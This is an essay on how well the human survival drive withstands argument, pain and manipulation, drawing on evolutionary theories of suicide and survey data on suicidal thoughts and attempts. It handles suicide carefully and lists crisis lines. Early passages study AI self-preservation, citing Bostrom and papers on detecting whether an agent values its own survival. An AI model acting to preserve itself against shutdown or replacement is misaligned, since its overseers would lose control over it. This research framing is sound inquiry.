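# Humans reasoned or persuaded out of self-preservation: what the record shows about how robust a survival drive is

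## What it would mean for a survival drive to fail

A survival drive is the set of dispositions that keep a person alive without calculation: fear, pain, the dread of death. Most people also have reasons to live that they could state, such as children to raise or work to finish. Some people still choose to die because of pain, an argument, a leader, a faith or a cause, but far more come under the same influences and refuse. Both groups bear on a question from the theory of rational agents. If an agent can work out that staying alive serves its aims, does also valuing survival for its own sake give it any protection against bad arguments and manipulation?

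Anyone who is in distress or thinking about suicide can get help now from local emergency services, a doctor or a crisis line. People in the United States can call or text 988, and people in the United Kingdom and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. For people elsewhere, the Find a Helpline directory lists free services by country.

### Survival as a means and as an end

An agent wants some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others only because they serve another aim (instrumental values). Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia, but only as a way to save her life. If that person were convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it, even though they would still care about saving her. Instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs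 about facts, so a false belief is enough to remove one.

A mathematician who wanted to live only to finish a proof would have no reason left to live once the proof was done or someone had convinced them it was worthless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a machine's continued operation likewise stops being useful when its task is complete or another system can take over. Still, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nearly any agent whose goal extends into the future has some reason to survive to pursue it, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. He thought humans also seem to value survival partly for its own sake.

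An agent may value survival for its own sake or only for what it brings, and ordinary behaviour does not reveal which. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines one agent that maximises E[Σ γᵗ · 1(aliveₜ)], its expected future time alive, with later moments discounted by a factor γ. A different agent maximises E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ], its expected discounted reward, and stays alive only because it must be alive to collect reward. The two can act identically as long as living on brings reward. They differ when it stops doing so, or when the agent believes it has stopped. Choices under extreme pressure can therefore reveal why a person stays alive in a way that everyday self-care cannot.

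People fit neither definition neatly. Someone who values continued existence values an outcome as they understand it, but much of what keeps humans alive is a response to cues. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point out that most of us stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless, and that nobody can hold off blinking for more than a few seconds. Some evolutionary theorists go further and deny that humans have any single survival instinct. The difference between valuing existence and responding to cues matters a good deal for persuasion. An argument that death is not really the end directly targets the value someone places on existing, but it does not stop an injury from hurting.

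### When a second reason to live helps

Samuelson and Swinkels were asking why people care about food or sex at all, when reproductive success is the only thing that natural selection rewards. Their answer carries over to survival. In their model an agent accepts or rejects some option, such as eating the food in front of it. From imperfect signals it forms an estimate, δ, of how much accepting would improve its chance of success, while the true improvement is Δ. It accepts when y + δ > 0, where y is a liking for the act itself, over and above the act's consequences. The best value of y satisfies

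E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be indifferent exactly when accepting makes no difference to success on average. If its estimates are right at that point, the best built-in liking, y, is zero, because any other value can only cause mistakes. If they are wrong there, some non-zero y is better.

A fixed disposition should weigh more heavily against an agent's reasoning on matters where that reasoning is less trustworthy. Suppose the true improvement averages a + bδ, where δ is the agent's estimate and b measures how much that estimate reveals about the truth. The best y is then a/b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, y is 0.2. If b falls to 0.1, y rises to 1, which is enough to override practically any estimate the agent could form.

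Death is a special case because some errors leave no chance of correction. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp that may hold deadly snakes with a mushroom that may be poisonous. In their example, eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal 2 times in 1,000, and crossing an infested swamp 1 time in 1,000. But the mushroom nearly always makes the eater ill first, so the eater learns of the mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning and keeps crossing it until a snake kills them. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that selection should favour fear of dangers that we may underestimate "without discovering our error before they kill us", and that such a fear is useful partly because it persists despite contrary information.

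Computer simulations show a similar pattern. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird that hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors and got an extra reward for doing things it had not done recently. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, from 0 to 9. The extra reward helped greatly at intermediate depths, where in some cases the bird did as well as one that planned two steps further without it. The reward made no difference at zero steps, where the bird moved at random, and was not needed at eight or more, where the bird planned perfectly. Extra rewards can also do harm. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, who analysed them mathematically, mention agents that become fixated on the flicker of a noisy television screen.

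The answer to the opening question is yes, but only for an imperfect reasoner, who may gain a lot from the extra value, while a perfect one gains nothing. However, success in these models means offspring or worms eaten, not whatever the agent itself cares about. The models also assume that errors come from noise, whereas a persuader who picks arguments to suit the listener produces errors of a different kind. A disposition tuned to the noise of the past could be too weak to counter those errors, or could act on the wrong cues.

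### Veto or weight

A value placed on survival might act as a veto, so that no benefit could justify a fatal act, or it might count heavily but still be outweighed. Standard expected-utility theory rules out the veto, because its continuity axiom requires that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, is worth taking for a chance at something better.

A strict veto would also be impractical, because an agent that refused every act with any chance of killing it would never get into a car. A workable veto therefore applies only when the agent's estimate of the risk of death exceeds some threshold. A persuader can then avoid triggering the veto by lowering that estimate below the threshold, and doesn't need to offer a benefit large enough to overcome the veto.

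Soldiers have knowingly given their lives to shield comrades, and even one such case is enough to show that the survival drive does not override all other motives in every human. No collection of such cases can show how heavily the drive weighs against other motives, or in how many people it can be outweighed.

### A worked illustration

The following model is an invented illustration, with made-up numbers, and not a published result. An agent takes the fatal act when

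G > L + S × q

Here G is the good or relief the agent expects from the act, L is everything else that makes living on worthwhile to it, S is the weight of its survival drive, and q is its credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the act will end its existence.

Suppose L is 50, S is 100 and G is 120. An agent certain that the act will end its existence has q = 1, so it compares 120 with 150 and refuses. Without the drive it would have compared 120 with 50 and acted, so the drive alone accounts for the refusal. If someone then persuades the agent that it will almost certainly live on in another form, and q falls to 0.1, the agent compares 120 with 60 and acts, although its drive is as strong as before.

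With a stronger survival drive, the agent must be more confident that it will survive before it acts. With S at 100, it acts once q drops below 0.7. With S at 1,000, q must drop below 0.07, and with S at 10,000, below 0.007. But at q = 0, S × q is zero whatever the size of S, so the agent compares 120 with 50 as if it had no drive. A survival drive of any strength therefore gives an agent no reason to refuse an act it is certain it will survive.

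Two simplifications in the model have opposite effects. L stays fixed at 50, but a person who expects to go on existing may also expect to keep much of what L stands for, such as the company of loved ones, and would then have even less reason to refuse. The model also treats the whole drive as dependent on belief. If fear and pain contributed 80 points regardless of what the agent believed, the comparison at q = 0 would be 120 against 130, and the agent would refuse. Whether the human drive has such a part, and how large it is, are empirical questions.

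Models that treat suicide as a calculation have a deservedly poor reputation. In *It is Time to Kill the Economic Theory of Suicide*, Smith (2019) concluded that an influential economic model by Hamermesh and Soss, which compared the financial costs and benefits of staying alive, was fundamentally flawed and wrongly predicted that suicide rates rise with age. The inequality above serves to separate the ways in which a drive can fail, not to predict suicide rates.

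### Routes to failure

| Case | G | L | S | q | L + S × q | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 150 | refuses |
| Outweighing | 160 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 150 | acts |
| Belief change about death | 120 | 50 | 100 | 0.1 | 60 | acts |
| Weakening | 120 | 50 | 60 | 1 | 110 | acts |

When a survival drive is outweighed, it still works, but another motive is stronger, usually relief from pain or loyalty to people or a cause. Expecting less from continued life can have the same effect as a stronger competing motive, as when someone comes to believe, often wrongly, that nothing in their life will improve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* entry supports this account of competing motives. It reports that people almost never seek death for its own sake but see it, rightly or wrongly, as necessary for some further aim, and that many remain ambivalent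 and hope somebody will step in.

If an agent stops believing that an act will end its existence, its survival drive gives it no reason to avoid the act. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group, expected to continue at a higher level of being. Such a belief does not always depend on a doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suicidal people can have difficulty grasping that death is final, and may suppose that they will still be there to experience what follows. Whether an agent thinks an act will end its existence also depends on what it takes itself to be. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

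A survival drive weakens when the drive itself loses force through habituation, illness or injury. It can be hard to tell from behavior whether the drive has weakened or been outweighed, since a person who feels less fear and a person with a stronger motive may do the same thing. Telling these cases apart requires a separate measure of fear or pain.

Deaths under coercion belong in a separate category. Someone killed by force has made no choice, so the death is not evidence about the survival drive. Threats are harder to classify. Some philosophers hold that a death under threat is not suicide at all, but the encyclopedia questions this, because a person coerced into singing is still singing. It adds that a patient in severe pain from illness and a prisoner in the same pain from torture seem to have the same kind of reason to die. In the model, too, a threat simply lowers L. Deaths under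 threat are still worth separating because they are a poor test of resistance to argument. A captor who threatens torture makes the person's situation worse without persuading them of anything.

### Reasoned, persuaded, driven by pain

More than one of these three descriptions can be true of the same death, because each concerns a different aspect of it. "Reasoned" describes how the person reached the decision. Philosophers who write on the subject usually require that the person reason clearly, have adequate information and a realistic view of the world, and make a choice that fits their settled interests. "Persuaded" means that another person or a group supplied or changed the person's beliefs or motives. "Driven by pain" means that the motive was relief from bodily or mental suffering.

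The overlaps are often the important part. A persuader may find someone already in pain, and pain affects reasoning as well as motive. The philosopher Richard Brandt observed that depression makes people misjudge probabilities and focus on present suffering over possible future goods. In the model's terms, depression raises G and also makes the person underestimate L, so a conclusion that looks reasoned may rest on estimates distorted by the illness. David Hume thought the natural fear of death was a safeguard against this, since only careful deliberation would give anyone the courage to overcome it. Later findings reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do not fit this view well, because they show that the final decision is often impulsive and that the impulse often passes on its own.

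### Why a failure rate needs a denominator

To judge how robust a survival drive is, we need to know how many people came under an influence, including those who refused or left, as well as how many died. Ten deaths among twenty people who heard a leader's argument would suggest that the drive gives way easily, while ten among a hundred thousand would suggest that it almost always holds. The total number exposed is the figure most often missing, because people who listen and walk away leave few records.

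Most people with depression never engage in suicidal behaviour, yet some studies find that more than 90% of people who died by suicide had shown symptoms of depression. Anyone who looked only at the deaths might wrongly conclude that depression usually defeats the survival drive.

Counting everyone who was present is not enough either, because people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the survival drive. With G at 40 and L at 50, the agent in the model refuses even if S is zero. Similarly, someone who finds a preacher ridiculous doesn't need a survival drive to refuse him. A more demanding test includes only people who already feel a serious pull toward death, such as those with suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending their own life), and measures what share of them attempt suicide within a given period. Researchers call that share the transition rate.

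## Evolutionary theories of why humans can choose death and why few do

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, so an inherited tendency toward suicide ought to have died out long ago. In *The Evolution of Suicide* (2018), the psychotherapist C. A. Soper reviews twin and family studies that attribute 30% to 55% of the variation in suicide risk within a population to heritable factors, or about 17% excluding the part that overlaps with certain psychiatric conditions. Over enough time, selection in a large population can act even on a gene variant that changes reproduction by one offspring in 15 generations. Yet suicide seems to occur in every known culture, and a 4,000-year-old Egyptian poem mentions it.

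A harmful trait can persist because it has a hidden benefit or because it is a side effect of a beneficial trait. In the 1980s, Denys deCatanzaro of McMaster University argued that suicide has a hidden benefit for the genes of a person's relatives. Soper and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey think that suicide is a side effect of human intelligence. Their view implies that when humans began to reason about death, this created a new problem for a survival drive that serves other animals well.

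### Humphrey on the discovery of death

Humphrey made his argument in a 2018 paper, *The Lure of Death*, and in *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?*, a version for general readers in Sapiens. An animal can see that a companion has stopped moving, but not that its experience has stopped. That has to be deduced, and Humphrey assumes that only humans could do it. He supposes that they did so about 100,000 years ago, around when language and symbolism appeared, and that the idea spread quickly.

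The idea that death ends experience gave anyone who dreaded oblivion a new reason to stay alive, but someone in great pain might welcome oblivion because it would end the pain too. Other animals suffer and try to escape what hurts them, but on this account they cannot form the thought that dying would stop it. Humphrey calls suicide to escape pain clearly a mistake in terms of genes. It is often a mistake about the person's own future too, since he notes that many of those who die this way are young and would probably have got over the hurt.

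The later steps are more speculative. Early humans had never encountered this idea, so Humphrey argues that they had no immunity to it, innate or learned. He imagines suicide spreading like measles through an unprotected population, and wonders whether it contributed to the population crashes that geneticists infer from human DNA. He accepts that fossils cannot settle the matter. The date is also a guess, though Soper reaches a compatible one by different reasoning. He argues that a behaviour found in every known society, including small hunter-gatherer ones, probably existed before humans dispersed from Africa.

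To explain what holds suicide in check now, Humphrey points to religious, legal and civic deterrents, and Soper reads him as expecting the defences to be mainly cultural. If so, they may be easier to undo than an instinct would be. A group that convinces its members that a particular death is permitted, or even holy, has removed a cultural barrier, although fear and pain remain.

### Pain as motive, intelligence as means

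Soper calls his own theory "pain and brain". Pain evolved to be hard to bear, because an animal that ignored it would do nothing about the harm. A mature human brain can plan ahead and can understand death as a permanent end to pain. Pain and these mental abilities are each useful, but together they put nearly everyone at risk of suicide, since nearly all adults understand death and suffer at some point.

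*Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide* (Swanepoel and Soper, 2025) proposes an explanation for why suicide is so uncommon. It compares humans with orangutans, which live with a constant danger of falling, and polar bears, which live with a constant danger of freezing. Orangutans rarely fall and polar bears rarely freeze because both species evolved ways of coping with their habitats. The paper argues that humans similarly evolved ways of coping with the idea of suicide.

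If intelligence makes suicide possible, people who cannot grasp the idea of killing themselves should not die by suicide. The psychiatrists Abed and St John-Smith criticise other parts of the theory in *Evolution and suicide* (2025), but agree that it accounts for the extreme rarity of suicide before the age of ten and its absence among people with severe intellectual disabilities. Chatterjee and Rai, in *Choosing Death Over Survival* (2021), describe a "cognitive floor" that people rise above in adolescence. These patterns fit the theory but are not conclusive, because both groups also tend to live under close supervision, which would keep suicides rare whatever they understood.

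Soper finds no scientifically reliable account of a non-human animal deliberately killing itself, even though farmers, breeders and naturalists have watched animals for centuries and drug companies would have commercial reasons to want an animal model of suicide. Filmmakers reportedly staged the 1958 documentary scenes behind the popular story that lemmings kill themselves. Some animals die defending their colonies, but Soper excludes these cases because death is incidental to the defence.

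The philosopher David Peña-Guzmán argued in 2017 that some animals can die by suicide. Soper and Shackelford reply that natural selection would probably have eliminated such an ability, because an animal that used it would lose any offspring it had yet to produce. They add that anyone who thinks a species has the ability must explain what stops nearly all of its members from using it. That is a fair demand, but it depends on the assumption that these animals would want to escape pain in this way as often as humans do.

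### Two layers of defence

Soper argues that selection had to produce defences against suicide in particular, because he does not think humans have a single survival instinct that could have dealt with the new danger. Evolutionary psychologists generally expect selection to produce many specialised mechanisms rather than one all-purpose mechanism. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* (Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich, 2013) gives the fear of snakes and spiders as an example. A fear triggered by such cues may make a person hesitate to act, but it does not stop a thought about death from occurring or seeming attractive.

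Soper calls the outer layer "fenders", which keep most people fairly happy, hopeful and able to recover from setbacks most of the time. Abed and St John-Smith describe the normal human mood in this theory as somewhat warmer than neutral, with an optimism that lasts through adversity. Part of this protection comes from self-deception, such as screening out bad news before it hurts too much. If Soper is right about that, mistaken beliefs help keep people safe, and a more accurate view of their prospects would not always protect them better.

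Other fenders work on the idea of suicide itself. Cultures make it hard to think about, condemn it as wrong, or teach that it would be pointless because suffering could continue in an afterlife. This last teaching complicates the invented model in the previous section, in which a person who stopped believing that death was the end lost the protection of the survival drive. That change of belief can endanger someone who hopes to reach a better existence, but it can protect someone who wants relief from pain, because the expected relief also depends on death being the end. The agent in the model whose drive was outweighed valued the expected relief at 160 and staying alive at 150. If its credence that the act will end its existence falls to 0.1, and the relief shrinks in proportion, those values become 16 and 60, and it chooses to stay alive.

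Soper's theory covers only people in pain. He counts a death as suicide only if the person's main purpose was to end consciousness, which excludes people who expected a better existence after death. He also sets aside mass suicide and battlefield sacrifice, so the theory doesn't directly explain them.

The inner layer consists of "keepers", which come into play when psychological pain goes on for so long that death might begin to appeal. Some keepers numb the pain and so reduce the motive. Others sap energy and motivation, or impair the ability to plan, so that a person who thinks about suicide is less able to act. They should appear from adolescence onwards, when the hazard does, and they should be costly but usually recoverable. (The division into "pain-type" and "brain-type" defences is loose, since, as *Review of The Evolution of Life Worth Living* points out, the brain handles pain as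 well as planning.)

Lost energy, numbness and trouble planning are also symptoms of depression, and Swanepoel and Soper think many symptoms of depression, addiction and psychosis may be keepers. They cite evidence that depression is strongly associated with suicidal thoughts but only weakly with going from thought to action, which is what one would expect if depression made acting harder. They say doctors should still treat mental illness, and should also look for the pain underneath it.

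### What the theory predicts

Under Soper's theory, suicidal thoughts should often come early in a mental illness, because the symptoms are partly a response to them. If mental disorder leads to suicide, as is usually thought, these thoughts should tend to come late. Swanepoel and Soper also predict that long-lasting physical pain will raise the risk of both suicidal thoughts and mental disorder, since pain of any kind can become unbearable. Studies that follow people from before they fall ill could test both predictions.

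Another prediction is that the suicides that still occur should be hard to foresee. Swanepoel and Soper describe them as a "near-random residue" left over after the mind has done what it can with the information it has. They reason that a person's own defences have probably already detected and acted on any warning sign that a clinician can detect, so the sign no longer distinguishes those who will die from those who will not. They cite as support the poor record of attempts to predict individual suicides.

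That record is weaker support than it looks. Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2023), in a response to Soper and Shackelford, point out that any rare behaviour is hard to predict. A researcher who knew only people's age, sex and strength would do badly at predicting who would get into a fight over the next few months, but that wouldn't mean fights are random. Better predictions would require almost daily information about each person's relationships and quarrels, and no one has collected such information about suicide. Some people also give warning before they die by suicide. Gaffney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which 44.5% of 14,601 people who died by suicide had told someone of their intent.

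Gaffney and colleagues propose a rival theory, in which suicidal behaviour evolved mainly to signal a need for help that others haven't noticed or believed. The evolved aim is to survive in better circumstances, and death is a rare and tragic outcome. If they are right, in many suicide deaths the survival drive did not give way to an argument or a wish to die. The theory is hard to test, though, because it deliberately gives little weight to what people say they intended, and Gaffney and colleagues accept that they have not yet shown that the benefits outweighed the harms.

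Swanepoel and Soper's own reasoning also implies that suicide is not entirely random. Evolved defences could only have evolved to respond to cues that existed in the past. Swanepoel and Soper note that quick and highly lethal means were probably not part of ancestral life, and call them an Achilles' heel today. Access to such means should therefore still affect who dies. They recommend keeping such means out of reach, because the delay gives a crisis time to pass.

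### Objections to the inner layer

Abed and St John-Smith call the pain-and-brain theory the most persuasive evolutionary account of suicide available. They say many evolutionists would agree that human intelligence crossed a dangerous threshold and that selection responded with several layers of defence. But they doubt that most common mental disorders are among those defences, citing sex differences, chronic pain and mild depression.

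About 2.33 men die by suicide for every woman worldwide. In the countries with the highest rates, the rate is just above 10 per 100,000 for women and above 45 for men. Abed and St John-Smith argue that if disabling disorders hold suicide down, women should have more of them. Women do have more mild and moderate depression, but psychotic depression affects the sexes more equally, and schizophrenia affects about 1.4 men for every woman. Men also make up between 56% and 69% of psychiatric inpatients around the world. Abed and St John-Smith therefore ask how selection lowered women's suicide rate without giving them more severe illness.

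A supporter of the theory could reply that a defence triggered by danger will be most active where the danger is greatest, so men might have both more severe illness and more suicide. But this reply would fit almost any pattern. Abed and St John-Smith are less convincing when they dismiss the idea that women die less often because they use less lethal methods. They object that young women have a high rate of self-harm and a low rate of death, but less lethal methods would produce that pattern.

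Abed and St John-Smith's argument from chronic pain addresses a prediction that Swanepoel and Soper made themselves. Pain clinics all over the world treat people who have been in pain for years. These patients have more anxiety and depression, but Abed and St John-Smith know of no reports that they have more psychosis, and think someone would have noticed by now. An absence of reports is weaker evidence than a study that looked for more psychosis and found none. Swanepoel and Soper also expect different people to develop different mixtures of symptoms, and the extra depression is partly what they predicted. The objection counts mainly against treating psychosis as a defence against pain.

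Mild and moderate depression pose a more serious difficulty for this two-layer theory. Depression suppresses the warm, optimistic mood that forms the outer layer of defence. In severe depression, exhaustion and poor concentration could protect the person instead. But in milder forms, a person loses much of the optimism and keeps most of the energy and ability to plan. It is hard to see why selection would have favoured losing one defence before the other was ready. Swanepoel and Soper could say that mild depression is an early stage of a response that usually goes no further, but then they would need to show that it lowers the risk of suicide at that stage.

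Alternatively, a loss might cause both depression and suicidal thoughts without either causing the other, and some disorders may have evolved because they move other people to give care. Abed and St John-Smith suggest applying the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. They also suggest testing whether a disorder goes away when the suicidal thoughts do, as would be expected if it is a response to them. Until someone has done that work, it is reasonable to hypothesise that some evolved defences exist, but the claim that depression or psychosis is one of them is much less secure.

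### DeCatanzaro's formula

DeCatanzaro began from inclusive fitness, the principle that a gene can spread by helping copies of itself in its carrier's relatives as well as through the carrier's own children. Scientific American's *Is killing yourself adaptive?*, a column by the psychologist Jesse Bering, gives his formula from about 1986:

Ψi = ρi + Σ bk ρk rk

Ψi is the degree of self-preservation that selection would favour in individual i. ρi is i's remaining reproductive potential, roughly the number of children i can still expect to have. The sum runs over i's relatives, and ρk is the remaining reproductive potential of relative k. rk is how closely i and k are related. It is 0.5 for a parent, child or sibling, 0.25 for a grandparent, aunt or nephew, and 0.125 for a first cousin. bk is the effect of i's continued existence on k's reproduction, from −1 for the greatest harm to 1 for the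 greatest help.

The formula is about which genes would have spread in the past. It has no bearing on what anyone's life is worth or whether anyone should go on living.

Even if its assumptions are accepted, the formula gives a negative result less easily than one might expect. In an invented example, a young adult can expect two children and has two siblings who can each expect two. If the young adult's existence cost each sibling a tenth of their reproduction, Ψ would be 2 − 0.2, or 1.8. If it cost both siblings all of their reproduction, Ψ would fall only to zero. For someone who will have no more children, whether Ψ is negative depends only on whether they help or hinder their relatives, and older people often help by caring for grandchildren or passing on what they know.

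People cannot observe b, so in practice the theory relies on whether they feel like a burden, a perception that Bering says may be correct or incorrect. In people in distress, it is often incorrect. Aubin and colleagues explain that depressed people pay more attention to negative information about themselves and less to positive information, so they probably overestimate how much of a burden they are. They conclude that suicide in depression does not directly benefit any genes, even those of relatives, and did not do so in the ancestral past.

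DeCatanzaro tested his ideas in a 65-item survey of the general public in Ontario and several other groups, including older people, psychiatric inpatients, prisoners, and gay men and women. The results, published in 1995, showed that suicidal thoughts were more common among people with poor reproductive prospects and a low sense of worth to their family. Among younger people, heterosexual activity best predicted having fewer such thoughts, while among older people money, health and feeling like a burden mattered more. A later study by other researchers found the same trends. But loneliness, illness and hostility from others could produce all these correlations without any evolved calculation about relatives, and deCatanzaro warned that an observational survey could not establish causes.

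The theory explains suicide among the young least well. Aubin and colleagues doubt that a healthy adolescent's death could help relatives reproduce, and think such deaths are more likely to result from evolved mechanisms that have malfunctioned. Chatterjee and Rai cite higher suicide rates after age 60 as evidence for the theory. However, Aubin and colleagues report that suicide has become increasingly common among young adults in some rich countries since the 1970s, especially young men, whose reproductive potential is near its peak.

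The logic also fits other animals badly. Bering notes that if it were right, it should apply to every social species. It does work for insects whose workers never breed and die defending the nest, since their own ρ is zero and they protect close relatives. But in 1978 O'Connor worked out the conditions in which a starving nestling might be expected to give up its life for its siblings, and real nestlings did not do so, even though the whole brood starved as a result.

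### Did the older drive suffice?

Because suicide is rare, Soper infers that humans evolved new defences against it. He argues that pain and intelligence would lead to many more deaths if these defences had not evolved alongside them. But humans already dreaded injury and death before they could reason about either, and that dread might by itself explain much of the rarity. Soper leaves anxiety off his list of anti-suicide defences because it comes from much older mechanisms that humans share with many other species, but those mechanisms kept working after people learned what death was. Measuring their contribution would require studying people who lack fear or pain but can otherwise think normally.

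People can attempt suicide after very little deliberation. Humphrey cites a survey of 306 patients in Chinese hospitals after a suicide attempt, in which 35% had thought about it for less than ten minutes. The ability to reason about death, which made suicide possible, may therefore be barely in use when the risk is greatest.

If the ability to reason about death is what separates humans from animals that never kill themselves, then the survival drive humans inherited from those animals was not always enough to prevent suicide once humans could reason this way. Selection had shaped the drive in animals that could fear a predator but could not see their own death as a way to end pain.

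## How often the drive fails: surveys, death records and follow-up studies

About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 1.1% of all deaths that year, according to estimates in the World Health Organization's *Suicide data*. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* gives a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people, age-standardised to allow for differences in the mix of ages between populations. The rate had fallen slightly from 9.0 in 2019 and by 35% since 2000, although the number of deaths rose from 703,000 in 2019.

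An annual rate of 8.9 per 100,000 adds up to about 0.65%, or 1 person in 150, over a life of 73 years, roughly the world average. Suicide's share of all deaths is higher, partly because the world's population is still fairly young and so has fewer deaths from the diseases of old age. On either measure, about 99 people in 100 die of something else.

These figures are inexact. Of the 183 countries in WHO's estimates, only 86 had death records good enough to use directly. WHO has to model the rates for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Officials also record some suicides as accidents, homicides or deaths of undetermined intent. WHO thinks such errors are more common for suicide than for most other causes of death, because of stigma and because some countries treat suicidal behaviour as a crime. IHME, a health statistics institute at the University of Washington,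 estimates that 746,000 people died by suicide in 2021, including 519,000 men and 227,000 women. That is within 3% of WHO's total, but the two organisations probably rely on many of the same records, so their estimates could share errors.

WHO (2026) released a newer round of estimates, covering 2000 to 2023, on 2 October 2026. *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the new round also revised earlier years and moved COVID-19 from second to first among the causes of death in 2021. The suicide figures for 2021 here come from the previous round. Suicide's share of deaths can also change when the number of suicides does not. If 727,000 people had died by suicide in 2023, when 61 million people died of all causes, the share would have been 1.2%.

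Doctors and coroners record the cause of a death and, where possible, whether it was intentional, but seldom why the person wanted to die. As far as anyone can tell, most suicides follow illness, pain, loss or a crisis rather than persuasion by someone else. The global suicide rate therefore measures how often the survival drive fails under all the pressures of ordinary life combined, and deaths that followed persuasion are too few to noticeably affect it. A low rate also doesn't show that people resist manipulation well, since most people never meet anyone who tries to talk them into dying.

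### From thought to attempt

The transition rate covers only people who have already considered suicide. Jollant and Leon (2024), in *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population*, used a French telephone survey repeated seven times between 2000 and 2021, with a new random sample each time. Interviewers asked 133,827 people aged 18 to 75 whether they had thought about suicide in the past 12 months, whether they had ever attempted it, and whether their latest attempt fell within those 12 months.

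On average, 4.7% of people had thought about suicide in the past year and 0.5% had attempted it. The transition rate from suicidal thoughts to an attempt was 7.7% (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 8.6%), so more than nine in ten people who thought about suicide did not attempt it that year.

The transition rate varied from 4.5% in 2005 to 11.9% in 2014 and 6.5% in 2017. Jollant and Leon saw no clear trend over the 21 years. They give these changes little weight because attempts are so rare that a small change in how many people report one has a large effect on the ratio.

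The 7.7% reflects the survival drive and everything else that holds people back, including their children, hope and a lack of opportunity. Some of the 4.7% may have had only a passing thought, since the interviewers did not define thinking about suicide. There are also errors in the other direction, because the survey left out adolescents, prisoners and psychiatric inpatients, and fewer than half of the people approached in 2021 took part.

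### One year in France, per 100,000 adults

In 2021, out of every 100,000 adults in France, about 4,200 thought about suicide, 500 attempted it and 13 died. (The figure for deaths covers the whole population, so it is only approximate for adults.)

Dividing 500 by 4,200 gives 11.9%, but the survey's own transition rate for 2021 was 9.3%, probably mainly because the two calculations count different people. The 500 includes everyone who reported an attempt, even those who said they had not thought about suicide that year. In their methods, Jollant and Leon count an attempt toward the transition rate only if the same person also reported suicidal thoughts. Their abstract describes it more loosely, as the ratio of the yearly rates of attempts and suicidal thoughts. A rate of 9.3% among 4,200 people is about 390 people, which leaves about 110 who reported an attempt but no suicidal thoughts.

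A person might do that because they acted on a sudden impulse, did not want to admit to the thoughts, or misunderstood the question. The number 110 is approximate. Rounding alone can't explain the difference, since even 450 attempts among 4,249 people would give 10.6%. But the 4,200 and the 500 come from a report on people aged 18 to 85, and Jollant and Leon's rate covers people only up to age 75.

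Surveys also miss anyone who died, but adding the 13 deaths to the 500 attempts would raise the ratio only from 11.9% to 12.2%.

### Who goes on to make an attempt

Using the surveys from 2010 onwards, Jollant and Leon compared people who had attempted suicide with people who had only thought about it. A previous attempt had by far the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 11.1 after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If someone's chance of an attempt would otherwise be 5%, multiplying the odds by 11.1 raises it to about 37%.

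The true figure may be lower. Jollant and Leon write that they counted a previous attempt only if the person had also attempted suicide in the past year. Taken literally, that rule would mean that nobody who had only thought about suicide had a history of attempts, and no odds ratio could be calculated. The actual coding must have been looser, but if it left out even some older attempts, the association would look stronger than it is. Other studies have also found that a previous attempt raises the risk.

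One possible reason is that an attempt makes a later one less frightening, which would mean the drive has weakened through habituation. Another is that the person was more vulnerable all along, so both attempts have the same cause. A survey with only one interview per person cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The transition rate also fell with age, from 13.8% among people aged 18 to 25 to 7.3% among those aged 26 to 55 and 4.8% among those aged 56 to 75. Jollant and Leon suggest that young people may be more impulsive and more exposed to contagion through the media. Studies elsewhere have had mixed results on whether age makes a difference. People with lower incomes or in lower-status occupations also had higher rates.

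Many other characteristics had no significant association with going from suicidal thoughts to an attempt: gender, education, employment status, living alone, living in a city, current major depression, smoking, heavy drinking, cannabis use and body mass index. In France, 7.2% of men with suicidal thoughts had made an attempt, compared with 8.0% of women. Yet men die by suicide at more than twice the rate of women worldwide, so the number of deaths depends on much more than how often thoughts lead to attempts.

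The result for depression fits Swanepoel and Soper's claim that depression leads to suicidal thoughts but has little to do with acting on them. However, the support is weak. Only 537 people in the study had attempted suicide in the past year, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and some other studies do find one. The interviewers also measured depression on the day of the interview, which could be many months after the attempt. And because everyone in the comparison had thought about suicide, those who were not depressed presumably had some other serious trouble, which would make depression look less important than it is.

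Self-control may matter more. Jollant and Leon cite a meta-analysis of cognitive tests in which people who had attempted suicide showed poorer inhibition and riskier decision-making than people who had only thought about it. The same tests did not distinguish people with suicidal thoughts from people without them. Jollant and Leon regard these findings as preliminary, but if they hold up, some of what keeps people with suicidal thoughts alive is the ability to stop and weigh a decision, which is part of reasoning.

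### A year or a lifetime

*Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany* (Gonzalez-Alvarez, Talamo and colleagues, November 2026) reports similar figures. It used a panel run by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, in which 27,102 adults answered questions about suicide online or on paper during 2024 and the first days of 2025. In the year before the survey, 6.0% had seriously thought about taking their own life and 0.6% had tried to. At some point in their lives, 18.0% had thought about it and 4.8% had tried.

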